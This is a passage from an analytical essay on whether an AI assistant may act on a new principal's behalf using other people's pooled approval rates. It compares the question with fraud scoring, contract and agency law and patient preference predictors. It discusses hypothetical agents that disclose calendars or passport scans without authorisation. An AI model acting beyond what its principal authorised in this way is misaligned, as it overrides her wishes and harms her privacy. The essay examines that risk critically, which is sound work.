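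However, the 5 per cent is an average over everybody who might refuse. The agent could reach it by overriding one principal in ten half the time and never overriding the rest. It is also an average over refusals, so people who use the agent heavily count for more. If a tenth of principals make half the refusals and the agent never overrides them, an overall rate of 5 per cent means it overrides 10 per cent of everybody else's refusals.

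A pure population prior gives every new principal the same estimate for a given request. Once that estimate passes the threshold for acting without asking, the agent overrides everyone who would have refused, and they bear all of its errors. If 98 people in 100 let an assistant see their listening history, and 98 per cent is above the threshold, the assistant will also look at the other two people's history without asking them.

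No threshold can give each new principal an individual guarantee unless the agent asks every time. Two people may look identical to the agent even though one would approve a request and the other would refuse it. The agent must treat them alike, so it either acts against one person's wishes or asks the other unnecessarily. Calibrating separately for groups of similar people reduces the problem, but it remains within each group.

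In Wu and colleagues' results, the hybrid's accuracy varied widely between participants. It mistakenly overrode 15.2 per cent of refusals overall, but none for 37.2 per cent of participants and more than 10 per cent for over half. Its average accuracy was 97.6 per cent for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. These two groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in AI, their use of it or their concern for privacy, so a designer couldn't have used those traits to identify in advance the people the model would predict poorly.

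### Who is in the pool and how they were asked

The average approval rate in a pool can also be wrong for a new principal who differs from the people in it. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants under 25 chose "always share" 35.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent for those over 55. People who knew AI tools well also chose it more often. The first users of a new assistant are likely to be young and familiar with AI, so a prior based on their answers will probably be too permissive for later users.

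The agent's behaviour can also distort the pool. Suppose 600 of 1,000 principals would let it send a passport scan and 400 wouldn't. The agent can ask only those who have stored a scan with it, and 90 per cent of the willing have done so but only 30 per cent of the unwilling. It collects 540 approvals and 120 refusals, an approval rate of 82 per cent when the true rate is 60. The higher figure is right for a new principal who chose to store a scan, but far too high for one whose employer set up the assistant and loaded her documents into it.

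Cui and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Measure a model's error by the typical gap between its estimates and the true approval probabilities. With high probability,

error ≤ √(C/2π) + bias

Here π is the smallest chance that any decision enters the records, and C combines the errors from limited data, imperfect training and a model too simple for the task. The bias is the gap between how often people approve in the recorded cases and how often they would approve in all cases. More data can shrink C but doesn't change the bias. The bias disappears if, among people with the same known features, those with a recorded answer approve as often as those without one. A designer who knows everybody's age can therefore correct for too many young users in the records by giving older users' answers more weight, but can't do the same for wariness if nobody recorded it.

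Once the estimated approval rate for a request passes the threshold, the agent stops asking for consent, so it won't find out if later principals feel differently. Asking a small random share of them anyway would let the agent correct its estimate, though some of the questions would be unnecessary.

Then there is the matter of what counts as an approval. The answers in Wu and colleagues' study give very different rates depending on how a designer treats "yes, but ask me next time":

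| Tool and domain | Approvals among firm answers only | Every yes, including "ask me next time" | "Always share" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music, entertainment | 100% | 98% | 68% |
| Banking, finance | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| Cloud storage, travel | 52% | 74% | 18% |

The middle column estimates whether a principal would approve this act if the agent asked, which is p in the decision rule. The right-hand column estimates whether she is content for the agent to act without asking her. Cui and colleagues trained their models on this narrower definition of approval, and point out that someone who hasn't granted automatic sharing might still agree when asked. In banking, an agent that treated the middle figure as permission to stop asking would disregard the wishes of about half of all users, who approved only if it asked again.

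People's answers also depend on what they believe about the request. When the vignettes included data the task didn't need, participants who thought it was needed agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for those who saw that it wasn't. A pool of approvals therefore partly measures how convincing past requests were. If a travel site used to say it needed a passport number for domestic flights, the approvals it collected are poor evidence of what a principal would approve if they knew the number wasn't needed.

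Survey answers and real records probably err in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues asked about privacy before showing the vignettes because earlier research had found that this makes people more careful, and they wanted participants to answer as cautiously as they would when training a real assistant. Users of a commercial product answer without this preparation, in the middle of a task and often after many similar requests, and some approve out of habit without reading. A designer who treats those approvals as considered answers will set the prior too high, and the agent will then act without asking new principals who would have read the request and refused.

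## Starting from similar people, as fraud scoring does

When people disagree, a designer can replace the population prior with an estimate from a group of similar principals. Telephone companies and banks use the same idea to detect fraud, because they have to judge a customer's first calls or payments before they know her habits.

### How a telephone company judges a first call

*Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, describes a system for finding fraudulent telephone calls. The system keeps a signature for each account, a short summary of which calls are likely on that account. A signature has several components, such as how long calls last, when the customer makes them and which numbers she dials. Each component lists probabilities, such as a 40 per cent chance that a call lasts less than two minutes.

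A new account has no calls to summarise, so its first signature comes from other customers. The company collects the calls on a large number of legitimate accounts over a fixed period, such as 60 days. For each component of the signature, such as call length or time of day, it sorts these accounts into segments that it can recognise from the first call or first few calls. When a new customer starts calling, the system places her in one segment for each component and copies that segment's probabilities into her signature. She can therefore resemble one group of customers in how long she talks and another in whom she calls. With six components and ten segments for each, a new account could start with any of a million signatures.

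After each call, the system updates the component:

A(n+1) = (1 − w)A(n) + wX(n+1)

Here A(n) is the list of probabilities after n calls, and X(n+1) has a 1 for the new call's category and a 0 for every other category. The weight w determines how quickly old calls lose influence. If w is 0.05 and the starting segment gives a 2 per cent chance that a call lasts more than an hour, one such call raises that chance to 6.9 per cent. With the same w, the starting segment still has about half the weight after 14 calls but only a tenth after 45, so a busy account's signature soon depends mostly on its own calls.

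To score a call x, the system compares its probability under the account's signature, A, with its probability under a fraud signature, F, which comes from past fraudulent calls on many accounts:

score = log(F(x)/A(x))

If a call has a probability of 0.001 under the account's signature and 0.05 under the fraud signature, the ratio is 50 and the score is about 3.9. Another call may be just as unusual for the account but have a probability of only 0.0005 under the fraud signature. Its score is about −0.7, so the system doesn't treat it as suspicious. One call is rarely enough to establish fraud, and the system usually flags an account only after several high scores.

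Borrowing the first signature from legitimate customers lets the system catch subscription fraud, in which somebody opens an account with no intention of paying. Every call on such an account is fraudulent, so if the system built the signature from those calls alone, the fraud would look like the customer's normal behaviour. Cahill and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which needed 30 days of honest calls before it could set an account's thresholds, doesn't work for these accounts.

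Fraudulent calls could still distort the signature later. With w at 0.05, 20 calls of more than an hour would raise the probability of such a call from 2 to 65 per cent, and the next one would look ordinary. The system therefore leaves calls with high scores out of the update and always includes calls with negative scores. It includes calls with slightly positive scores only some of the time, and less often as the score rises. But the system then takes longer to adjust when an honest customer changes her habits.

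An AI agent needs a similar precaution with actions it took without asking. If it records each one as an approval, its estimate of how likely the principal is to approve rises every time it acts, even though she has told it nothing.

### What a comparison with everybody misses

Carminati, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *BANKSEALER*, measured how well a bank can judge new customers in this way. They used nine months of records from a large national bank, in which 92,653 customers made 718,927 transfers, or fewer than eight each on average. Their system builds a profile of each customer's past transactions and gives a high score to a new transaction that doesn't fit. For customers with very few transactions, it also uses the profiles of the most similar customers. It has nothing to match new customers on, so it compares their transactions with everybody's.

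The records contained no known fraud. The researchers therefore added invented frauds, modelled on real attacks, until these made up 1 per cent of the test transactions. They then counted how many of the frauds were among the 1 per cent of transactions with the highest scores:

| Invented fraud, bank transfers | Established customers | Customers with few transactions | New customers |
|---|---|---|---|
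| Stolen login, foreign connection, money sent abroad | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Stolen login, domestic connection, money sent within the country | 84% | 93% | 42% |
| Customer's own transfer redirected within the country | 17% | 61% | 3% |

For new customers, the fraud-scoring system caught nearly all the frauds that would look odd on almost any account, but almost none that resembled ordinary transfers. A population prior has a similar weakness, since it doesn't protect a person whose objections are unusual.

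Carminati and colleagues think an artefact explains why similar customers look like better evidence than a customer's own long record in the middle column. When a customer has made only two or three transfers, even an ordinary-looking transfer can differ greatly from those few and get a high score.

### Comparing cardholders with their peers

In their review *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), Bolton and Hand suggest using peer group analysis, a method they presented in 2001, against money laundering. It compares an account with similar accounts over the same period instead of with its own past. For example, a large card bill in December may be unusual for a customer but normal for her peers, who are also buying presents.

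Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) tried the method on about 4,000 real card accounts in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*. They described an account's activity over any period with three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how varied the types of merchant were. To choose peers, they divided three months of history into eight parts and calculated these numbers for each, which gave 24 numbers per account. An account's peers were the accounts whose 24 numbers were closest to its own.

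During the fourth month, the researchers compared each account's last seven days with those of its 100 nearest active peers. They measured the deviation with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the peers differ from one another:

D = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y holds the account's three numbers, μ holds the peers' averages, and C is a matrix that records how much the peers' numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If a customer spends 320 euros in a week and her peers average 200, D is 3 if their standard deviation is 40 euros, but 1.2 if it is 100. The system flags the account if D exceeds a threshold.

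About 6 per cent of the accounts suffered fraud in the fourth month. To test whether choosing peers helped, the researchers also ran the method with all other accounts as the peer group. They concluded that some accounts follow their peers closely enough for fraud to show, and that the method can find frauds that wouldn't stand out against the whole population. Fraud among the peers can distort the comparison, so one version used only the 75 per cent of peers that had stayed closest to their own peer groups.

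The method doesn't suit every account. A search for the 100 nearest accounts always finds 100, even if none of them is close. Weston and colleagues therefore measure the quality of a peer group by the average squared distance between the account and its peers over time. People who use their cards very often are hard to match, because accounts with few transactions are unlikely to follow the same pattern.

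As tested, peer group analysis doesn't solve the problem of starting with no history for a person. The researchers used only accounts with more than 80 transactions and chose the peers using three months of history. An agent with that many answers from a principal could use them as the baseline instead of peers.

### Information available before the first transaction

Sometimes an organisation knows the peer group in advance. Weston and colleagues mention employee fraud, where investigators can compare people with the same job description, and health-care fraud, where they can group doctors by region and speciality. An employer knows a new accountant's job before she starts, so a monitoring system can compare her first day with other accountants' work. Microsoft's detection of unfamiliar sign-ins, by contrast, stays off until a new user has built up some history.

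An employer's assistant could start the same way with a new employee, from the answers of colleagues in the same role. Those answers are probably a fair guide to which work documents she would let it share with a supplier. They are a much weaker guide to what she would let it share from her private calendar, because people in the same job can have very different lives outside work.

A bank can also look at who is receiving a payment. *Fraud detection system for the faster payments system* (Zoldi and Mayer, 2021), a United States patent, describes a score that draws on profiles of both the payer's and the payee's accounts, along with payment activity across all customers or a segment of them. Even when the payer is new, the payee may have a long record. An agent could similarly use the record of whoever is asking for data. If many principals have refused to send a passport scan to a particular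 booking site, the agent has a reason to ask a new principal before sending hers, whatever group she belongs to.

### Two groups and a calendar

In the following invented example, principals belong to one of two groups. The relaxed group contains 70 per cent of them, and each member approves 97 per cent of requests to disclose her calendar. The wary group contains the other 30 per cent, and each member approves 40 per cent of such requests, depending on the occasion. The agent doesn't know which group a new principal belongs to, so its estimate that she will approve is

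p = 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.80

Suppose she refuses the first request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that she is in the wary group:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03) = 0.18 / 0.201 = 0.90

One refusal raises the chance that a principal is wary from 30 to about 90 per cent, because wary principals refuse 20 times as often as relaxed ones. An approval changes the estimate much less, because relaxed principals approve only about 2.4 times as often as wary ones. The fraud score uses the same kind of ratio, which compares the probability of one observation under two different profiles.

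| Answers so far | Chance she is in the wary group | Estimated chance she approves the next request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% |
| One approval | 15% | 88% |
| Two approvals | 7% | 93% |
| One refusal | 90% | 46% |
| One refusal, then five approvals | 9% | 92% |

Suppose a question does the principal 1 unit of harm, an unapproved disclosure does 10, and an approved disclosure brings 5 units of benefit. If the agent considers each request separately, it can disclose the calendar without asking once p, the probability that she would approve, reaches 0.90. It therefore asks a new principal twice and, if she approves both times, stops asking.

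The formula for updating telephone signatures would change the estimate much too slowly here. With w at 0.05, one refusal would lower it only from 80 to 76 per cent. That rate is reasonable for a customer who makes hundreds of calls. But a principal may answer only a few questions in her first week, so the agent needs to learn a lot from each answer.

For this one request, a well-chosen population prior initially works as well as the groups. A beta distribution with the same average and the same spread between principals would also give 46 per cent after a refusal. Groups help because an answer to one request can inform the estimate for another. Suppose the agent could also send the principal's itinerary to her colleagues, which relaxed principals approve 80 per cent of the time and wary ones 10 per cent. The estimate for the itinerary starts at 59 per cent and falls to 17 per cent after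 she refuses to disclose her calendar, although nobody has asked her about the itinerary. If sending it is also worth 5, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.87, less than the loss from asking a question, so the agent neither sends the itinerary nor asks about it.

This inference works only if the same people are wary about both requests. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study shared freely for travel and health but mostly refused for finance, and an agent that assumed a single level of wariness would misjudge that person. Cahill and colleagues avoid the same problem with telephone calls by choosing a separate segment for each component. A designer could have separate groups for money, health and work, but the agent would then learn nothing about one domain from an answer in another.

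The designer also has to find the groups. Hollmén's *User profiling and classification for fraud detection in mobile communications networks* proposes first identifying groups from call data and then assigning each user to one. The same could be done with approval records, or collaborative filtering could use them to find similar people without defining groups. An agent could also place a new principal in a group by asking her a few questions when she installs the agent.

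Real people may not divide into groups as neatly as those in the example. When Carminati and colleagues plotted bank customers by their spending habits, most formed one dense cloud, with a few small groups and isolated individuals around it. If people's answers about permissions form a similar cloud, any boundary through it will separate people who are nearly alike, and the agent will treat them differently.

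### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Fraud analysts want to know whether the account holder made a payment, while an agent needs to know whether its principal would agree to one. When a payment gets a low fraud score, the bank carries out an instruction that somebody, probably the customer, has already given. When an agent's estimate passes the threshold for acting, its principal hasn't given any instruction about that act. If the estimate is wrong, the bank fails to stop a thief, whereas the agent itself does something its principal didn't want.

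The two also differ in how they should treat surprising data. Cahill and colleagues leave a surprising call out of the customer's signature because a thief may have made it. A refusal, though, comes from the principal herself, and a surprising one is often the most useful answer the agent has. A designer who copied the fraud method too closely would discard the answers that show a principal is unlike her group.

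Refusals don't have a common source either. Cahill and colleagues can combine all cases of one kind of fraud into a single signature, partly because the same fraudster often attacks several accounts. But one principal may refuse to share her medical records and another her location for unrelated reasons. The agent therefore has no general "refusal signature" to compare a request with, and has to estimate how people like this principal answer each kind of request.

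Refusals of consent are easier to predict than fraud in one respect, because they are much more common. Bolton and Hand consider a detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of fraudulent records and 99 per cent of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records it flags are really fraud. In Wu and colleagues' study, about 31 per cent of firm answers were refusals. With refusals at 30 per cent, an equally accurate detector would be right about 98 of every 100 requests it flagged. No existing model predicts consent nearly that accurately. Asking for consent is also less awkward than sending a fraud alert, which may suggest to an innocent customer that the bank suspects her.

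However, a bank is more likely than an agent to find out about its mistakes. Card fraud usually comes to light fairly early, as Bolton and Hand note, because the cardholder sees a strange payment and has good reason to dispute it. Money laundering can take years to establish, and any fraud that nobody notices is recorded as legitimate. Unwanted acts by an agent may be more like laundering. If an assistant shows a woman's calendar to a hotel, she gets no bill to alert her and may never find out.

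An agent that learns from complaints can greatly overestimate approval if people don't report every action they object to. Suppose it discloses calendars 1,000 times without asking, the principals would have refused 200 times, and they complain about one in ten of the unwanted disclosures. The records then contain 20 complaints. If silence counts as approval, the estimated approval rate is 98 per cent, when the true rate is 80 per cent. An agent with the threshold of 0.90 from the calendar example would keep disclosing calendars when it should ask. The designer should therefore estimate approval rates only from principals' answers to the agent's questions.

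Fraudsters also adapt to detection systems. Cahill and colleagues write that sophisticated fraudsters keep their activity on each account below most thresholds. Principals have no reason to evade their own agents, but a company that wants their data might. It could word a request to resemble one that most people approve, or split a large request into several small ones that each look harmless.

### People who don't fit their group

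Cahill and colleagues observe that accounts of customers with unusual but honest habits may regularly exceed a fraud system's fixed thresholds and set off false alarms. Separate thresholds for each customer segment can help, but only if the customer's segment includes people with similar habits.

In the calendar example, about 3 per cent of relaxed principals refuse the first request, perhaps because that day's calendar shows a medical appointment. The agent then rates them as probably wary and keeps asking until they have approved five requests in a row. They answer at least six questions, while most other relaxed principals answer two. The agent also stops offering to send their itineraries, though most of them would have wanted these sent. They may not notice this loss, because the agent has taken no action for them to correct.

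Someone who refuses every time fits neither group. The agent will class her as wary, but its estimate of the chance that she will approve can never fall below the wary group's 40 per cent. Doing nothing would then have an expected loss of at least 2, so the agent keeps asking however often she refuses. For a principal who always approves, the estimate can never rise above 97 per cent. If an unapproved act would be 50 times as bad as a question, the agent would need an estimate of 98 per cent to stop asking, so it would never stop.

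The designer can prevent this by allowing for people who belong to no group. Suppose the agent gives a 5 per cent chance that a new principal has some other approval rate, with every rate equally likely, and reduces the chances of the two groups in proportion. After ten refusals, the estimate falls to 17 per cent, and the agent stops asking. The extra possibility has little effect while a principal behaves like her group, but it lets her own answers outweigh the group's once there are enough of them. Telephone signatures work the same way, because the starting segment counts for less with every call.

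The agent may also fail to notice that somebody is unusual. Of the wary principals, 16 per cent (4.8 per cent of all principals) approve the first two requests. The agent then treats them as relaxed and stops asking, although they would refuse 60 per cent of later requests. Their expected loss is 6 per request, compared with 1 if the agent had asked, and the agent won't discover its mistake unless they complain.

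People in a smaller minority fare even worse. If only 3 per cent of principals were wary, the starting estimate would be 95 per cent, and the agent would disclose everyone's calendar from the first day, just as it would with a population prior. Whether an unusual person is asked too many questions or too few therefore depends on whether the agent can tell that she is unusual. The group method doesn't protect someone with a rare preference and an ordinary profile.

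### Groups based on age, sex or religion

Personal traits can help predict answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, younger participants chose "always share" more often than older ones. But a threshold can turn a small difference between groups into a large difference in how the agent treats them. Suppose younger principals approve a certain request 96 per cent of the time and older ones 92 per cent, and the agent needs 95 per cent to act without asking. It will then ask every older principal and no younger ones. For every 100 requests in each group, the agent will take four actions that younger principals would have refused, and will ask older principals 100 questions, 92 of them needlessly.

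Older people could reasonably object that their assistant is slower and interrupts them more because of what other people their age have said. Younger people could object that the agent asks for their consent less. In many countries, it may also be unlawful to give customers worse service because of traits such as sex, race or disability.

Leaving age out of the model doesn't necessarily make the outcome equal for both age groups. If three-quarters of principals are young, the overall approval rate is exactly 95 per cent, so the agent acts without asking anyone. It then does something the principal would not have approved in eight of every 100 requests from older principals, twice the rate for younger ones. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is 94 per cent and the agent asks everyone. Both groups are then asked equally often, but 96 of every 100 questions the agent asks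 younger principals are needless, because those principals would have approved anyway.

A model can also reconstruct a trait that the designer left out. A travel assistant's records show which passengers order halal or kosher meals and which dates they refuse to travel on. If the assistant groups principals by their bookings, some groups may largely correspond to religions. Grouping by region or job title can have a similar effect.

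Grouping principals by their answers about permissions is easier to defend than grouping them by personal traits. The answers bear directly on what the agent may do, and a principal can change them if the agent has misunderstood her, which she can't do with her age. Answers may still correlate with traits, so the designer should compare how many needless questions and unapproved acts people with different traits experience. That comparison requires information about age, religion or disability that many principals won't want to give an assistant, and in a small group, people may be identifiable from their approval records alone.

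## Whether other people's approvals can count as a new principal's consent

Suppose pooled records were so good that the assistant could be 99 per cent sure the woman with the conference trip would let it send her passport scan to a booking site. She still hasn't told it that it may. It could make three different claims about her:

- Prediction: she would approve if the assistant asked.
- Authority: the assistant reasonably believes that she has authorised it to send the scan.
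- Consent: she has agreed to it.

The prediction can be true even if she has never thought about the matter. Authority depends on what she has said and done and how a sensible assistant would understand it. Consent depends on something she herself has done or, according to philosophers who regard consent as a state of mind, on an attitude she has taken towards the act.

Any of the three can hold without the others. A man might gladly lend his ladder, but a neighbour who takes it without asking doesn't have his consent, however well she has predicted his answer. If the woman, thinking only of her address, tells the assistant to send the site whatever it needs, the assistant may reasonably believe she has agreed to send the scan, though she hasn't.

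Approvals pooled from other people are direct evidence for predicting whether a new principal would approve. They can help to show that she authorized an action only when she has said or done something that needs interpreting, because other people's habits help to show what a request normally includes. They can't amount to her consent. Even if consent is a state of mind, other people's approvals are at best evidence of her attitude, and she may not have one if she has never considered who should see her passport.

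### Custom and past dealings in contract law

Courts often have to decide how much other people's habits can determine what two parties agreed to. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for commercial transactions, covers this. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* gives New York's version.

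Under this section, a course of dealing is conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that gives them a common basis for understanding each other. A course of performance is repeated conduct under the current agreement that one party knows about, has a chance to object to, and accepts. A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place or occupation follow so regularly that others can expect it. It can affect parties who have never dealt with each other if they work in that trade or know, or should know, about the practice.

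Courts must read all of these as consistent with the express terms of the agreement where that is reasonable. Where it isn't, the following order applies, with the highest priority at the top:

| Source of meaning | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Express terms | The principal's instructions and settings |
| Course of performance | What she has knowingly accepted during this task |
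| Course of dealing | Her approval history from earlier tasks |
| Usage of trade | A general practice that she knows or should know about |

On the first day, the assistant has the woman's request but no history, so only general practice can fill the gaps. Pooled approvals are usually not regular enough to count as a usage of trade. In Wu and colleagues' study, most answers about travel documents were some kind of yes, but few were "always share", so they hardly show a general practice of letting assistants use such documents without asking.

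She also can't know what the records contain, because they are on a company's servers. A party who relies on a trade usage in court must prove that it exists and give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. An assistant that acts on private statistics gives its principal no notice. Besides, trade usage helps a court interpret an agreement the parties have already made, but doesn't create one.

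*Nanakuli v. Shell*, a case about asphalt supplies in Hawaii, shows how custom can affect a contract when both parties know the custom. The contract set the price at Shell's posted price on delivery. The buyer, a paving company, claimed that suppliers customarily gave "price protection", which let a paver keep paying the old price on work it had already bid for. According to Casebriefs, a website for law students, Shell had raised its price only twice before under the contract and had given price protection both times. The jury could find that two occasions made a course of performance, though one wouldn't have been enough. Shell had followed the custom itself, but someone who installed an assistant this morning may not know what its other users allow.

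The code also helps interpret silence. If an assistant shares the woman's calendar ten times without her knowledge, her failure to object isn't acceptance. But if it tells her each time and she can easily object, her silence is some evidence that she accepts the sharing.

### What an agent may reasonably believe

Agency law deals more directly with what one person may do for another. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, doesn't treat a computer program as an agent, so its rules are only a comparison here. Section 2.02, as quoted in Open Casebook, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's "manifestations" (her words and conduct) state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what she means, it must follow that meaning. Otherwise, it should understand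 her as a reasonable person in its position and circumstances would.

Custom is part of those circumstances. According to Chest of Books' *Scope Of Agent's Authority*, an extract from a treatise on contracts, an agent with power to collect the interest on a loan can't collect the loan itself, at least before it is due, unless custom or the lender's acquiescence allows it. By similar reasoning, a request to book a trip probably covers an ordinary hotel deposit if she can't get a room without one. It is more doubtful that the request covers sending the passport scan, which isn't necessary to her objective if another site would make the same booking without it.

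But custom can't replace the principal's words and conduct. In another example from Open Casebook, an administrative assistant buys the boss a five-dollar coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably has no actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine and not from anything the boss said or did. Like the magazine article, statistics on other people's approvals don't come from the principal, even if they are right about what the principal would like.

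The law sometimes holds a principal liable for acts she didn't authorise, but it does so to protect other people. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that an agent can bind a principal if a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. A jury instruction from the New York State Bar Association (2020) adds that an agent can't obtain or prove this authority by its own acts. Under a separate rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, someone who carelessly lets a third party believe that an agent acts for her may be liable for the third party's loss. The woman might therefore have to pay a hotel for a room she never agreed to book.

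### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Doctors face a similar question when a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions. They usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Data from other patients can help answer the factual question, but the moral claim needs a separate argument.

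Surrogates are often wrong about which treatments a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, mostly matters of life and death, and surrogates guessed their answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

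Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that none would otherwise. In the situations where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These situations were probably easier than the rest, but the rule matched the surrogates' accuracy without using any information about the individual patient.

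In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how they would survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes, experiences and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then compare a patient with these people and estimate what she would want. The method is much the same as using a peer group to estimate whether a new principal would approve an act.

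### The objection to bare statistics

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares such predictions with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company operates 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city and another operates the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. If the witness is right four times in five, the chance that it belonged to the larger one is still 96 per cent. A civil claim usually needs a probability only a little above 50 per cent, but most American courts wouldn't find the larger company liable without evidence about the particular bus.

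One possible reason is that the figure would still be 99 per cent if the smaller company's bus had hit her. Approval rates have the same weakness, because they stay the same when the assistant is working for someone who objects.

Sharadin then imagines a patient who has refused palliative care in an advance directive, a document that sets out her wishes in case she later can't express them. The hospital gives her the care anyway because people like her have a 99.94 per cent chance of preferring it. Nobody recommends using a predictor this way, but her complaint is surprisingly hard to identify. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, ignoring the directive makes her more likely to get what she wants. For agents, the order of priority in contract law suggests that an express refusal should prevail over any general practice, however common.

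Sharadin considers two explanations for the unease about such cases. One is that the prediction violates a person's autonomy by treating her preferences as products of her age, sex or education instead of her own reasons. The other, which he finds more tempting, is that the prediction only sounds disrespectful. A guest who knows that his host listens to public radio, and that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, can bring wine without assuming that the radio determined her taste. Sharadin doesn't choose between the explanations. He concludes only that anyone who worries about bare statistics in court should worry about them in medicine too.

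The wine example suggests that predicting someone's preferences needn't insult her. But a guest doesn't need permission to bring a bottle, and the host can leave it unopened. He would need her permission to open a bottle from her cellar, even if the same statistics suggested that she wouldn't mind. Sending a scan of the principal's passport is more like opening the bottle from the cellar, because the document is hers and she can't undo the disclosure.

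Two well-designed models could also make different predictions about the same person. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that a designer must decide which facts to include and how heavily to weigh them, and that several models may be reasonable. If predictions counted as consent, whether the person had consented would depend on which model the company had installed.

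### Personal data and later replies

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, try to answer the autonomy objection by using different data. They propose further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The model might then detect a preference that is unusual for someone of her age and background.

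People may also care how others work out their preferences, an objection that Earp and colleagues attribute to Mainz. Someone might not want doctors to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if the inference is correct. Earp and colleagues reply that use of the predictor should be voluntary whenever possible, and that people should choose in advance which data it may use. An assistant that tried to infer the woman's wishes from her data on the first day might have to read her emails to predict whether she would let it read them.

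Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to critics of their proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. One objection is that a prediction should be certain to match the patient's wishes. They answer that neither a surrogate nor the patient herself could meet that standard, and that the fair comparison is with current practice. They also cite an early prototype from a team that included two of their critics. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, which is at least as accurate as surrogates are typically estimated to be.

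Surrogates seem fairly open to preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using them, while the other five said they decided according to the patient's best interests. But many thought that surrogates should control how decisions are made, and some feared that predictors might become a way to deny patients expensive care. An assistant whose maker earns a commission on bookings calls for similar caution, because the maker would profit when the assistant predicts approval.

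### A principal who can answer

The argument for predicting a patient's wishes is strongest when nobody can ask her. Doctors must still decide, and withholding treatment is also a decision. A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time can then be useful because relatives do no better. An assistant can usually ask the principal herself, so it should judge its prediction against her answer rather than a relative's guess.

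Earp and colleagues also note that doctors can never fully verify a prediction about an incapacitated patient. Even if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. A designer can test an assistant's predictions by asking principals, and so has little excuse for relying on unchecked ones.

The difference between patients and principals isn't absolute, because a principal may be unreachable when a decision is due, and she can't answer every question a long task might raise. But an assistant can often wait or find another hotel, while a doctor may have no such option. The woman was also available when she gave the assistant the task, so it should have asked then about any deposit it could foresee.

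Patients, too, could often have answered earlier. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve while she still can. The draft would save her some work, but the directive would have authority because she had approved it.

### Using a prediction only to decide whether to ask

A defender of pooling might say that the assistant never treats a high estimate as consent and uses it only to decide whether asking is worthwhile. This is a good reply when the assistant then asks or does nothing, since neither needs the principal's consent. But if it decides not to ask and sends the scan, it has done something that needs her consent. Even if the decision rule shows that acting is better for her in expectation than asking, that doesn't show she has let the assistant make that choice for her.

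The assistant therefore needs to consider what she has authorised before it uses the estimate. It can ask whether her words and conduct, as a reasonable agent would understand them, cover the act:

| | She would probably approve | She might well refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Her request covers the act | Go ahead, for example by paying an ordinary refundable deposit | Ask, for example before booking a room she can't cancel |
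| Her request doesn't cover the act | Ask, for example before enrolling her in a free loyalty scheme | Ask or do nothing, for example about letting a site keep her passport scan |

This test changes the result for the loyalty scheme. Even if 99 per cent of travellers would join, someone who asks the assistant to book a trip hasn't asked it to enrol anyone.

It won't always be clear what a request covers, and other people's behaviour can help the assistant work it out. The most useful evidence would be what people think they are asking for when they say "book me a trip". Approval records measure something slightly different, because someone may approve an extra step she never thought was part of her request.

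This approach leads to more needless questions, but the principal can reduce them by giving a general permission. For example, she might let the assistant take small, reversible steps without asking whenever at least 98 per cent of similar people would approve. The assistant could then rely on the pooled estimate because she had agreed to that method. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest something similar for patients, who could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or population data to guide their treatment. The permission would have to specify the kinds of act it covers, because a principal who agreed to "anything most people accept" would have little idea what she had allowed.

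### Defaults that most people want, and defaults that make people speak

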